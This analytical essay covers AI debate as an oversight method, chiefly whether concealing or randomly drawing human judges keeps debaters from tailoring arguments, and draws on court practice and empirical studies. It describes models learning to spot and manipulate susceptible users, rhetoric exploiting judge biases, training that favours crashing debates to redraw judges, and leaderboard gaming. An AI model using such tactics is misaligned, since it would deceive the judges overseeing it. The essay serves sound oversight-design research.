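Suppose that Alice gets a clue about the judge's type and guesses right with probability g, whichever type came up. If she uses the tailored argument for her guess, she wins with probability

0.8g + 0.2(1 − g) = 0.2 + 0.6g.

Tailoring the argument to her guess beats the general argument when g is above 5/12, or about 42%. A blind guess is right 33% of the time, so a fairly weak clue is enough to make tailoring worthwhile. The gain is small at first. If she guesses right half the time, she wins 50% of her debates, five percentage points more than with the general argument and thirty fewer than with full knowledge.

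Past verdicts can help Alice work out a hidden judge's type if the judge never changes. Suppose she starts with the argument tailored to type A, which has a 40% chance of winning. If she wins, the probability that the judge is type A rises from one third to two thirds, and the same argument now has a 60% chance of winning again. If she loses, types B and C become more likely, and an argument tailored to one of them has about a 47% chance. Either way, she now does better with a tailored argument than with the general one. Averaged over both cases, she has a 52% chance of winning the second debate. If she tries each tailored argument ten times, she can expect about eight wins with the one that matches the judge and two with each of the others. She can then use the matching argument and win close to 80% of the time.

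If a new hidden judge is drawn at random for each debate, the same thirty trials give Alice about four wins in ten with each tailored argument, and more with the general argument. She can't use past verdicts to predict who will judge next, so training pushes her towards the general argument. Real debaters learn more slowly, since they get new questions and have far more than four arguments to choose from. The comparison still shows why concealment needs a random draw to keep working throughout training.

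### Litigants who choose their judge

The United States has 94 federal district courts, where federal civil cases normally begin. U.S. Courts' *Conference Acts to Promote Random Case Assignment* (2024) explains that most of them have plans for choosing judges at random, but some plans give a case to a judge in the division of the district where the plaintiff filed it. If that division has only one judge, the plaintiff can choose the judge by choosing where to file, which is called judge shopping.

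Judge shopping can happen on a large scale. According to Talking Points Memo's *Judge Shopping Is Destroying The Courts' Credibility. Judges Shrug, GOP Senators Cheer*, an opinion article, plaintiffs in the mid-2010s filed over a thousand patent cases a year, a quarter of the national total, before one judge in Marshall, Texas, a town of 23,000 people. Later, nearly one in four patent cases went to a judge in Waco, Texas. After the district that includes Waco changed its rules, early signs suggested that plaintiffs were returning to Marshall, which is in a different district. A random draw stops people from choosing a judge within the pool it covers, but it doesn't stop them from choosing a different pool.

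In March 2024 the Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, called for judges to be drawn at random from across the district in civil suits that seek to block or compel enforcement of a state law statewide or a federal law nationwide. The Conference reasoned that having a local judge matters less when the ruling affects people far beyond the area. According to U.S. Courts, random assignment is also meant to keep courts from picking judges for their perceived ability. Irving and colleagues suggested roughly the opposite, giving better judges more weight.

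The policy isn't binding. Van Tatenhove (2024) wrote in *Guidance for Civil Case Assignment in the District Courts*, a memo sent to judges three days after the announcement, that the policy did not limit each court's legal authority to divide up its own work. The Northern District of Texas, where several high-profile challenges to federal policy had gone to judges in small divisions, soon declined to change its rules. It still assigned cases by division in September 2026, according to KERA News' *Fort Worth-based Chief Judge Reed O'Connor can heavily influence some federal policy* (2026). A Senate Republican introduced a bill on judge shopping in July 2026, but court observers interviewed for *GOP Bill To Curb Judge Shopping May Have Limited Effect* (Bublé, 2026) didn't expect it to make much difference.

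Even when a court follows the policy and the plaintiff can't choose the judge, the parties can still tailor their arguments. They learn the judge's name after the draw and can write every later motion with that person in mind.

Debaters in AI debate don't usually choose their judges, but other people might. A company that needs its product approved through a debate has a reason to pick lenient judges. And if a system sends each question to a specialist judge, whoever words the question has some influence over who judges it, much as a plaintiff can influence who hears a case by choosing which division of a court to file in.

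#### Drawing again until the right judge comes up

An announced draw also fails to prevent judge shopping if people can withdraw and try again. *Judge Shopping & Schedule A (Guest Blog Post)* (Fackrell, 2026) describes this in the federal district court that covers Chicago. The cases are intellectual-property suits against many defendants at once, often online sellers, whom the plaintiff lists in an attachment called Schedule A. Some plaintiffs who draw a judge they don't want immediately drop all but one defendant. They then file a new case against the others, and the court draws a new judge. Some repeat this until they draw a judge from a certain group.

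Fackrell compares this to cheating at roulette by reducing a bet after seeing where the ball will land. Some plaintiffs say they are only complying with different judges' views on how many defendants may share a case, but most of the claims still move away from the judges who have been sceptical of these suits. Some judges have imposed sanctions for the practice. By the time Fackrell wrote, at least some plaintiffs had begun to drop all but one defendant, wait a while and then dismiss that one too.

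In the holiday example, Alice could do the same thing by abandoning the debate whenever she drew a thrifty judge. Half the pool are hikers, so she would need two draws on average, and her win rate would rise from 80% to 90%. An AI system might learn to do this without anyone intending it. If some outputs crash the debate software and developers rerun crashed debates with a new judge, training could favour crashing after an unwelcome draw. Developers could prevent this by keeping the same judge for the rerun or by counting a crash as a loss. Concealing the judge would also prevent it, because a debater who doesn't know which judge was drawn has no reason to prefer a new draw.

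The Judicial Conference's committee also anticipated that a plaintiff could avoid a district-wide draw by filing a narrow case in a single-judge division and later amending it to ask for a nationwide order. The memo suggests that if the amendment comes within, say, thirty days, the judge should send the case back for that draw.

### Courts that draw judges and hide them for a while

Federal appeals courts come closer to using both measures. Three judges usually hear each appeal, and lawyers file written briefs long before they argue in person. *Prepping for the Panel (Or Not)*, a guide from the law firm Carlton Fields, lists when each court names its judges. Ten of the thirteen courts, all but the Fourth, Seventh and Federal Circuits, announce them in advance, mostly one to two weeks before the hearing and at most about a month before. In the Fourth Circuit, lawyers find out on the morning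 of the hearing, at 8:30 according to a lawyer's 2013 post, *Reflecting on Secrecy in 4th Circuit Panel Composition*.

The stated reason for this secrecy is to stop lawyers from tailoring their arguments. *Random Assignment of Judges at the Court of Appeals*, a two-part post on the law blog The Race to the Bottom, cites Judge Frank Easterbrook of the Seventh Circuit, who wanted lawyers to prepare "to face the circuit as a whole" instead of particular judges. In AI debate terms, he wanted them to argue for the pool average.

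Easterbrook complained that many lawyers still aimed arguments at one judge once the hearing began, for instance by reminding a judge of an opinion he had written. The court had hidden its judges while the lawyers were writing and preparing, but it couldn't hide them in the courtroom. A written debate doesn't have this problem, since the judge never has to appear.

Assignment in these courts is also not fully random. The Fourth Circuit's *FAQs* describe a computer program that assigns cases without the judges' involvement. The program is meant to have every judge sit equally often with every other, and to send a case back to judges who have already dealt with it. A lawyer who argued an earlier motion in the same case therefore has some idea of who might hear the appeal. In the three-type example, Alice could use a clue like this if it raised her chance of guessing the judge's type from 33%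 to more than 42%.

#### What early naming was worth

For years, the appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, named its judges before the lawyers wrote their briefs. *The Race to the Bottom* quotes a 1998 letter from Harry Edwards, then the court's chief judge, who gave the parties' convenience as the main reason. He added that some parties might settle to avoid certain judges, although he thought they were wrong to believe they could predict the outcome from the names. Jordan (2007), in *Early Panel Announcement, Settlement and Adjudication*, found signs that early naming encouraged settlement, but described the effect as "far from dramatic".

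This is only weak evidence that knowing the judge is worth little. Parties may have had other reasons not to settle, and the number of settlements doesn't show whether lawyers wrote better briefs when they knew the judges. The court later switched to naming its judges about thirty days before the hearing. After that, no federal appeals court named its judges before the lawyers filed their briefs.

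The Race to the Bottom argues that the secrecy is unnecessary. A brief has limited space, and most of it has to persuade the whole panel, so passages aimed at one judge could only be a small addition. Writing for particular judges is also risky, because one may drop out. The point about space seems reasonable for a panel of three, but it is much less reassuring for an AI debate with a single judge, where a debater can write every sentence for that judge.

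The same post objects that secrecy makes it harder to check that the draw was random, which applies more directly to AI debate. Judges sometimes leave a panel because of illness or a conflict of interest, and whoever picks the replacement could choose a judge whose views on the case are already known. The Race to the Bottom doesn't claim that this happens, only that outsiders couldn't detect it if they never learned who was on the original panel.

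AI developers could record which judge was drawn before each debate and publish the record after the verdict. Outsiders could then look for cases where a different judge was substituted, and the debaters would learn the judge's name too late to use it. But the published records would attach a name to every verdict, and developers might later train debaters on them. If those debaters found out who was judging them, they would already know a good deal about what that person finds convincing.

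## What can be hidden about a judge, and what hiding costs

Developers can hide a judge's name and still reveal most of what a debater would want to know. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues did roughly this in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Participants couldn't see who else was in a debate until they had finished it and filled in a feedback form. But the judge gave a probability for each answer before the first speech and updated it every round, and both debaters could see the figures. How well concealment keeps debaters from tailoring their arguments to the judge depends on which facts the developers hide, and hiding some of those facts also withholds information that an honest debater needs.

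### What developers can conceal

Developers can hide a judge's name by keeping it out of everything the debater reads and giving the judge a new label for each debate, because a permanent label such as "judge 17" would work just like a name in training. Hiding the name does little harm to an honest debater, as long as the debater still knows anything about the judge that is relevant to the question.

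Hiding the judge's expertise has a bigger drawback. Suppose two debaters disagree about whether a bridge is safe, and the honest one has noticed that the design assumes too little wind. An engineer will see the problem from one line, while a layperson needs a paragraph on how wind makes a bridge sway. If the honest debater doesn't know which of them is judging, it must either use some of its limited space on an explanation the judge may not need, or leave it out and risk the judge not understanding the problem. Hiding expertise also hinders the dishonest debater, because it can't tell which steps the judge will have to take on trust.

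A judge's opinion on the question is probably the most valuable thing to hide from a dishonest debater, since in the COVID-19 debates it predicted the verdict far better than the judge's general outlook did. It is also easy to hide, because judges can record it privately before the debate, as they did for Rahman and colleagues and in the 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues. But an honest debater who doesn't know the judge holds a false belief may never correct it.

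Michael and colleagues showed the debaters the judge's starting opinion, but this revealed very little. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the judge hadn't read, and in 91% of debates the judge began with a probability between 45% and 55%. We therefore can't learn from their results what happens when debaters see that a judge has a strong opinion.

Past verdicts are harder to conceal. Developers can't withhold them from a debater in training, because they use those verdicts to calculate its rewards. But they can hide which judge gave each verdict. They can also reduce each verdict to a win or a loss, which reveals less about the judge than a confidence level such as 75% would. This slows learning for honest debaters as well as dishonest ones.

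Courts can hide individual verdicts by having judges decide together. The Conseil d'Etat's *Concours interne de recrutement d'attachés d'administration de l'Etat* (2021), a dossier for a French civil-service exam, reprints a 2019 essay by Jacques-Henri Stahl on software that predicts court decisions. Stahl doubts that anyone could profile French administrative judges reliably, because they usually decide in panels and deliberate in secret. He adds that even signed decisions can mislead, because presiding judges sign the orders rejecting inadmissible claims as part of their job, and a simple count would make them look harsher than their colleagues.

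The judge's reactions during the debate include questions, comments, updated probabilities and the time taken to reply. The simplest way to hide all of them is to have the debaters finish before the judge reads anything. But then the debaters cannot find out partway through that the judge has misunderstood them.

### How the facts leak back

A judge who may speak can reveal several hidden facts in one sentence. Someone who asks, "Doesn't this result mean there's a 96% chance that the drug works?" has probably not studied statistics and is probably leaning towards the drug. Probabilities reported between rounds reveal less about the judge as a person, but debaters can use them more easily. If the judge moves from 50% to 70% for Alaska after Alice mentions passports, both debaters know that her point is working. In the experiments by Michael and colleagues, the reported probabilities were also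 likely to be sincere, because each judge was scored by the logarithm of the final probability they gave to the correct answer, minus a small penalty for every extra round. Under this rule, judges do best by reporting what they believe, and they gain nothing by misleading the debaters along the way.

Debaters can learn about a judge who says nothing. If only chemists judge debates about chemistry, the subject reveals the judge's profession. Drawing judges from the whole pool for every subject would prevent this, but then most judges of a chemistry debate would know little chemistry. A slow reply might also suggest that the judge is confused, and developers could hide the delay by releasing the judge's messages at fixed times. Michael and colleagues took a similar precaution with debaters, releasing both speeches together after noticing that dishonest debaters often took longer to write.

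Models can learn to use such clues without being told to. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. Unlike debaters, these models had no opponent to expose them. Nobody seems to have tested whether debaters also learn to pick out susceptible judges during training.

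A short calculation shows why they might. Suppose that a fraction f of the pool is susceptible to some manipulative argument. The argument raises a debater's chance of winning by a with those judges and lowers it by c with the others. A debater who can't tell the judges apart gains from using it only if

f·a > (1 − f)·c.

With f = 0.02, a must be more than 49 times c. An argument that raises the win rate by 40 percentage points with susceptible judges is then worth using only if it lowers the win rate with other judges by less than about 0.8 points. A debater that can spot susceptible judges, even without knowing their names, avoids this loss by using the argument only with them. Its overall win rate rises by just 0.8 points, so developers who watch only the average could easily miss what it is doing.

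### What a judge's questions contribute

The case for letting judges speak comes largely from experiments by Michael and colleagues. They recruited 19 people, most from New York University's debate team, who took turns debating and judging. The debaters had read the story and the judge hadn't. Each speech could be up to 750 characters and include up to 250 characters of quotation, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could then question either debater, say what still needed proving, and choose whether to continue or give a verdict. Over 154 debates, the judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% in consultancy.

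Michael and colleagues settled on this format after trying debates in which the judge stayed silent and the debaters took turns until both agreed to stop. The debaters weren't always sure whether they had answered a point, and an opponent could bait them into arguing it again. Judges were sometimes confused about basic things that nobody addressed. Many debates also ended too early because the honest debater overestimated how convincing their case was.

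These are good reasons to let the judge communicate somehow, but they don't show how much the questions improved accuracy. Michael and colleagues report no accuracy figures for the silent version, and the final format not only let the judge speak but also changed who ended the debate. Developers could prevent early endings by fixing the number of rounds. In earlier experiments with questions from the same collection, debates had one or two turns and no interaction, and they did not significantly improve accuracy. But those judges could also skim the story, which may have made them pay less attention to the debaters.

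A judge's questions seem to matter less in debate than in consultancy. In 52% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get crucial evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In debate, the opponent can supply that evidence, so the judge has less need to ask for it. In the 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, judges became more accurate even though they read finished debates and couldn't question anyone.

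Questions from the judge might still have prevented some of the errors in debates. In 17% of the wrong debate verdicts, the judge had misread or misinterpreted the question being debated, which an honest debater could have corrected if the judge had revealed the misunderstanding. But in 29% of them, the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition the judge held, which is easier when the judge is thinking aloud. Michael and colleagues don't report how the debaters discovered these intuitions, so we can't tell whether the judges' comments revealed them.

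Asking a question also does no good if the honest debater ignores it. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* reports how often different problems occurred in debates that ended with an incorrect verdict. The honest debater's failure to address the judge's questions came up as often as the judge's mistaken intuitions or prior beliefs. Inattentive judging came up five times as often as either.

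Letting the judge decide when to stop seems to have done more harm than good. In a quarter of the wrong debate verdicts that Michael and colleagues recorded, the judge had stopped after one round. In another 8%, the judge had stopped immediately after changing their mind, so neither debater could respond to the new reasoning. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring an extra round in both situations. Rahman and colleagues avoided the problem by running exactly three rounds, with a turn for the judge in each. A fixed length also prevents the debaters from inferring that the judge is still undecided when another round begins.

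Hiding the judge's running probabilities also does less harm than hiding its questions. The probabilities show both debaters who is ahead, but not what the judge has misunderstood. An honest but overconfident debater would benefit from seeing that the judge isn't convinced. But if the number of rounds is fixed, the debater can't stop early anyway, and a request to explain something would help it more than a number.

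### Honest debaters tailor too

Hiding the judge can prevent manipulation, but it can also hinder honest debaters, and that can do more harm than the manipulation would. A refutation has to start from something the judge already accepts, so an honest debater may need to know what the judge accepts.

A lawyer who doesn't know the judge may choose an honest argument that doesn't suit that judge. *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (2024) describes how American public defenders try to show that forensic software is unreliable. Some of the resistance they met came from a general trust in technology, some from the judge's or jurors' views of the police and forensic scientists, and some from difficulty with statistics. One defender said that a newer program was harder to challenge than an older one because its complexity made it harder to get a judge to recognise a problem. A defender might begin with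 an obvious error by the program if the judge trusts machines, or use an everyday comparison instead of figures if the judge struggles with statistics.

An invented example shows how much concealment can help the dishonest debater. A pool contains two equally common types of judge. The honest debater has two replies to a false claim, one suited to each type, but room for only one. The table gives the *dishonest* debater's chance of winning.

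| Honest debater's reply | Type 1 judge | Type 2 judge | Pool average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suited to type 1 | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Suited to type 2 | 80% | 20% | 50% |

If both debaters know the judge's type, the honest debater picks the matching reply and the dishonest debater wins 20% of the time. If neither knows, the dishonest debater wins 50% of the time, whichever reply the honest debater picks. The arithmetic is similar to the earlier example with three types of judge, but here only the honest debater has arguments tailored to the judge's type, so hiding the type hurts only the honest debater.

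If dishonest debaters win more often during training, honest debaters lose more debates and the incentive to be honest also weakens. A system that can choose its side gets much more reward for defending the truth when dishonest debaters win only 20% of the time, but it gets just as much for lying when they win 50%.

The example is unfavourable to concealment in two ways. First, it assumes that the honest debater has room for only one reply. Suppose it can fit in shorter versions of both replies, and that the dishonest debater then wins 30% of the time with either type of judge. Concealment then raises the dishonest debater's win rate by ten points instead of thirty. Longer debates reduce this increase further, up to the point where judges stop reading carefully.

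Second, a dishonest debater can't tailor its arguments to a judge it doesn't know. If the honest debater would also use different arguments for different judges, hiding the judge puts both at a disadvantage. The dishonest debater may lose more, because it is free to make things up. But it can often exploit a common misconception without knowing whether this particular judge holds it, while an honest debater may have to find out exactly where the judge has gone wrong. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

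Hiding the judge causes a different problem when the judge is also the person who asked the question. If Alice and Bob are advising a traveller with little money, the budget helps determine which destination is best, so an argument about prices helps answer the question. Michael and colleagues point out that debaters need a user profile, clues from the conversation or a chance to ask the user before choosing an answer. They also worry that debaters could talk the user into an interpretation of the question that works against the user's interests. One solution is to state the relevant facts, such as the budget, in the question and have someone else judge. The debaters then know what the traveller needs without knowing anything about the judge.

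### Giving honest debaters enough to work with

Developers don't have to choose between describing the judge in full and saying nothing. In the two-type example, if the honest debater picks the right reply with probability g, the dishonest debater wins with probability

0.2g + 0.8(1 − g) = 0.8 − 0.6g.

Anything that raises g therefore reduces the cost of concealment, whether or not it reveals who the judge is.

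One option is to publish general facts about the pool. If 90% of the judges are type 1 and the honest debater knows this, it can always use the reply suited to type 1, which will be right 90% of the time. The dishonest debater will then win 26% of debates. An honest debater who doesn't know which type is more common may be right no more than 50% of the time. Publishing the proportions is less useful when the types are equally common, though the honest debater at least learns to prepare for both. The dishonest debater can read the same facts, but after enough training both debaters will learn roughly what the pool is like from its verdicts, so publishing the facts mostly saves time.

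Another option is to require every judge to have a certain background and tell the debaters what it is. Developers might have all judges pass a statistics test, or read a page of definitions before the debate. If the two types of judge differ only in whether they understand a technical term, a page that explains it turns them into one type. The dishonest debater's win rate then falls to 20%, without anyone revealing anything about an individual judge. However, a test makes the pool smaller and probably more expensive, and a mistake in the definitions would mislead every judge. Definitions also won't help much with a judge who understands the argument but distrusts the people who collected the evidence.

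The judge could also choose questions from a fixed list, such as "define that term", "give a source" or "answer your opponent's last point". This limits how much each question can reveal about the judge. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A choice from eight questions carries at most three bits, because 2³ = 8. Telling two equally common types of judge apart takes one bit, while identifying one judge among 1,000 takes about ten. The honest debater can therefore learn which reply to use from a single question, even though more than a hundred judges remain possible.

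Over a debate, these bits add up, and three choices from the list of eight could reveal up to nine bits, which is almost enough to identify the judge. The real figure should be much lower, since the judge's choice of question will depend mostly on what the debaters have just said. Still, it makes sense to keep the list short and limit it to requests for content. A message like "I find Alice more convincing" would reveal the judge's opinion without telling either debater what to explain.

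If the judge's choice of question identified their type correctly nine times in ten, the dishonest debater in the two-type example would win 26% of the time, down from 50% with a fully hidden judge. But a dishonest debater with tailored arguments could use the same clue. To find out which side the list helps more, developers would have to run debates with and without it and count each side's wins.

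### Who should know the judge

Concealment can also keep the people who should notice a bad judge from doing so. Courts have faced this problem when they hid jurors or judges, usually for reasons other than preventing tailoring.

American courts sometimes keep jurors' names from the parties and the public because they fear threats, bribery or harassment. Lawyers usually still learn about the jurors' jobs and attitudes during jury selection, so anonymity does very little to stop them tailoring their arguments. Defence lawyers also object that anonymity suggests to jurors that the defendant is dangerous. This objection matters less in AI debate, because a judge who thinks the debaters are dangerous has no obvious reason to favour one over the other.

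Peru went much further in the 1990s, when it was fighting armed groups. Military courts tried civilians for treason before "faceless" judges, who kept their identities secret and did not sign their judgments. In *Castillo Petruzzi et al. v. Peru* (1999), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights considered the trials of four Chileans whom these courts had convicted. Prosecutors indicted two of them on 2 January 1994. Their lawyers presented a defence on 6 January, and a judge sentenced both to life imprisonment the next day. Peru defended its use of military courts by citing its constitution and states' emergency powers in times of public danger.

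The Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled that Peru had violated the defendants' right to an independent and impartial tribunal. It objected mainly to military courts trying civilians, but it also criticised the secrecy, reasoning that defendants who can't find out who is judging them can't assess whether that person is competent. Because the trials had so many other faults, we can't tell from the ruling whether the court would have accepted hidden judges in an otherwise fair trial.

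A French law of March 2019 leaves judges' names in judgments but bans anyone from reusing them to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict how individual judges behave. An amendment in the Assemblée nationale attached criminal penalties to the ban, and its sponsors wanted to prevent people from profiling and ranking judges. The Constitutional Council upheld the ban in a decision reprinted in the Conseil d'Etat dossier. It said that profiling could lead to pressure on judges and to litigants choosing their courts strategically, and found that the ban did not upset the balance between the parties.

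Of these reasons for hiding judges, the French one applies most directly to AI debate, because profiling judges lets debaters tailor arguments to them. But a legal ban is the wrong tool for AI debaters, because a debater in training will tend to use whatever information increases its reward, whereas a company may obey the French law for fear of the penalty. Developers therefore have to remove information that could be used to profile judges from what the debater reads, and keep published verdicts out of later training data.

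Removing a judge's name may not be enough to hide who the judge is. The French Senate had wanted to prevent any risk that readers could identify judges from published decisions, but a committee of the Assemblée nationale dropped this requirement because courts would have had to delete whole passages before publishing. Debate transcripts that contain a judge's questions or written reasons present the same difficulty, since a person's writing style can identify them.

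Threats and bribery are less of a concern with a debater that can only write speeches than with people who have a stake in the verdict, such as a company that needs its product approved. Developers who worry about this have to hide the judge from those people as well as from the debaters, perhaps even after the verdict.

The objection to faceless judges also applies to AI debate, even though a debater doesn't have a defendant's rights, because somebody has to be able to check that the judge was competent, had no stake in the answer and was really drawn at random. Developers can give independent reviewers the judge's identity and record while keeping both from the debaters. When a live verdict affects someone, for instance by denying them a loan, that person has much the same complaint as the defendants in Peru. Developers could tell them the judge's qualifications and let a reviewer investigate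 on their behalf. Written reasons would also help. Rahman and colleagues required their judges to justify each final verdict in writing, and a reviewer could use such a justification to find faulty reasoning without knowing who wrote it.

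## How debaters adapt to the whole pool of judges

Suppose developers draw a new judge for every debate and conceal the judge perfectly, so that debaters learn only the verdict. Alice can still learn from her rewards that people tend to believe a speaker who uses technical terms, even if she doesn't know who gave her those rewards.

### Training on the average verdict

If a win earns a reward of 1 and a loss earns 0, Alice's expected reward for a choice m of side, argument and style, made without knowing who is judging, is

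Σ pᵢvᵢ(m) = q(m),

which is the pool average. Developers who draw a hidden judge at random for each training debate are therefore training their debaters to raise q. Better evidence should raise q, but so will longer words if enough judges like them, and training will reinforce both.

Drawing judges at random makes verdicts noisier than they would be with a single judge who always reacts the same way, so such a weakness takes longer to find. But a verdict that goes Alice's way with probability q has variance q(1 − q), whether the uncertainty comes from differences between judges or from one judge who can't decide. If half the pool always falls for jargon and the other half never does, Alice's wins and losses look exactly like those from one judge who tosses a coin. A judge who sometimes presses the wrong button at random shrinks the gap between two styles' win rates. The draw leaves that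 gap unchanged, so the debater only has to wait longer to see it.

### How long a shared weakness stays hidden

Say a plain style wins 50% of debates across the pool and a jargon-heavy style wins 55%. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of verdicts needed on each style to tell them apart:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.55 × 0.45 + 0.50 × 0.50) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560.

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of seeing a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one. A researcher would need about 3,120 verdicts in total, which is a lot for an experiment with people but not for a training run of 10,000 debates.

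A debater in training doesn't need statistical significance either, because every win makes the winning style slightly more likely next time. After only 100 verdicts on each style, jargon will be ahead about three times in four, so training will usually already be drifting towards it.

A debater can find a weakness faster when more judges share it. In the table below, jargon raises Alice's chance of winning from 50% to 90% with susceptible judges and doesn't change it with the rest.

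| Share of judges who are susceptible | Pool average with jargon | Verdicts needed on each style |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 2 | 70% | 90 |
| 1 in 8 | 55% | 1,560 |
| 1 in 100 | 50.4% | 245,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50.04% | 25 million |

So random selection protects against a quirk found in one judge in a thousand, at least when the debater can't recognise that judge, but it offers little protection when one judge in eight has the quirk.

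In actual training, debaters vary many things at once and some questions are much harder than others, so it may take more verdicts than this to detect a preference for jargon. But a debater can use jargon in every debate, so every verdict provides some evidence about that preference, whereas a false belief about vaccines affects verdicts only when the debate is about vaccines.

### Rhetoric aimed at nobody in particular

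All of this assumes that people share weaknesses worth exploiting. The detective debates that Liu and colleagues wrote are the most direct test so far. They took four stories with known culprits and had language models argue over each one, with one side accusing the culprit and the other accusing an innocent suspect. Each side gave an account of the facts, an argument and a rebuttal. Liu and colleagues then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal to exploit one of four biases:

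- Anchoring: the speaker keeps returning to the facts in its opening account and arranges everything else around them.
- Fallacy oversight: the speaker relies on a faulty form of reasoning, such as pretending that there are only two possible explanations.
- Jargon: the speaker uses legal, forensic or other professional-sounding terms that add nothing to the argument.
- Verbosity: the speaker uses more words and adds another supporting reason.

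Each of the four stories had one unaltered debate and two versions of each of the four rewrites for each side, which gave 4 × (1 + 4 × 2 × 2) = 68 debates. Participants got an extra 50 cents for naming the real culprit.

The side that spoke first won 66.9% of verdicts when its own speeches were rewritten and 49.7% when its opponent's were. Half of that gap, 8.6 points, is the shift towards the rewritten side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The overall effect is therefore unlikely to be chance, but its size is uncertain. None of the four rewrites had a statistically significant effect by itself.

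| Rewrite | Shift towards the rewritten side (points) | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacy oversight | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |

Only about 75 people judged each kind of rewrite, far too few to measure an effect of this size. The differences between the four estimates are well within what chance would produce, so the table is no reason to think verbosity works better than jargon.

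The unaltered debates fit this explanation less well, because the first speaker won 70.8% of them, more than it won when its own speeches were rewritten. That would suggest the rhetoric helped only the second speaker. But just 72 people judged the unaltered debates, so the true figure could easily be five or more points higher or lower. The main comparison, between the two sets of rewritten debates, doesn't depend on this figure.

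The experiment's design also favored the rhetoric in one respect. Liu and colleagues left the other side's speeches unchanged, and the model that wrote the rebuttals never saw its opponent's wording. A debater facing heavy jargon therefore could not translate it into plain English or point out that it was empty. The measured effect is probably larger than it would be against an opponent who could react.

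Liu and colleagues kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six language models, so 8.6 points is probably an overestimate for typical rhetoric. But a trained debater would use whatever rhetoric had won the most verdicts over thousands of debates, which is a much more demanding selection than swaying one model out of six. By the formula above, about 520 verdicts per style would be enough to detect a style that raised a debater's win rate from 50% to 58.6%. Liu and colleagues told their models which tricks to use, so the experiment doesn't show whether debaters would find the same ones in training.

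Their data also show a larger possible weakness in judges, who were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to the speaking order. However, they kept the order the same in every version of a story, so the culprit's accuser always spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. The stories where it spoke first may have been easier. If people do favour whoever speaks first, developers can stop debaters from benefiting by assigning the order at random, but they can't randomise jargon because debaters choose their own words.

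### Fitting a crowd of anonymous voters

Companies have already tuned language models to a crowd whose members they couldn't identify. Chatbot Arena, run by LMArena, ranks models by public vote. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. A company doesn't know who will vote on its model's next answer, though the voters aren't a random sample, since they choose to take part and write their own questions.

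When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 on this ranking for what it called an experimental chat version of Maverick, one of the models, according to Willison's *Llama 4*. The version the public could download was different. LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental version to suit human preferences, and LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the experimental model's answers as consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. The ordinary version later came 32nd, according to a social-media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

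Meta had labelled the model "experimental", and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions. A customised version can appeal to a crowd with long answers and emoticons, which a company can add without knowing anything about the individual voters.

A company can also adapt to the voters without training on any votes, by submitting several models and keeping the one with the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 models that Meta tested privately on the site before Llama 4's release. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models in the ranking. The best of N scores is on average higher than a single score, even if all N models are equally good, because the highest score is partly due to luck. To show this, Singh and colleagues submitted the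 same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. The margins of error were around 20 points or more in each case, so some of the second gap may be luck too.

Developers of AI debate could make the same mistake. If they train ten debaters and keep the one that wins most often before hidden random judges, they select for whatever raises q, even if no debater was trained on those judges' verdicts.

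Training on data from the crowd also helps. Singh and colleagues gave copies of a model the same total amount of training but varied the share of Arena data. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena-style questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but brought limited benefits on other tasks. Some of the gain may come from practice with the kinds of questions Arena visitors ask rather than from learning what they like to read.

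The voters weren't necessarily wrong, since Chatbot Arena measures which answer people prefer, and people may sincerely prefer a chatty one. A debate judge has to pick the debater who is right. The Arena results show how readily developers can fit a model to the average of a large anonymous crowd, but they are weaker evidence of how often that would make a debate judge choose the wrong answer. The Arena models also had no opponent to point out that a long answer contained very little.

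### Beliefs that most judges share

Both debaters can use jargon if it wins debates, but a false belief shared by most judges in the pool helps only the debater whose answer it supports.

One such belief is that the AI is probably right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, had 106 freelancers each answer 48 difficult two-choice questions on law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to each question and knew that most of these answers were correct (the actual figure was 75%). They then spent about twenty minutes researching each question online.

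After the research, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer than before. Their confidence rose less when the answer was wrong, but it still rose, even in a group who could earn $15 for every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, since a participant who finds support for any part of the AI's explanation may take it as support for the conclusion. The bias may not be the whole explanation, because even an unbiased reader would become more confident in the wrong answer if the web pages on a tricky point of law tend to mislead non-lawyers.

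Participants answered correctly about 74% of the time, roughly what they would have scored by copying GPT-4. Ten other people who did the research without seeing any AI answer scored 73%.

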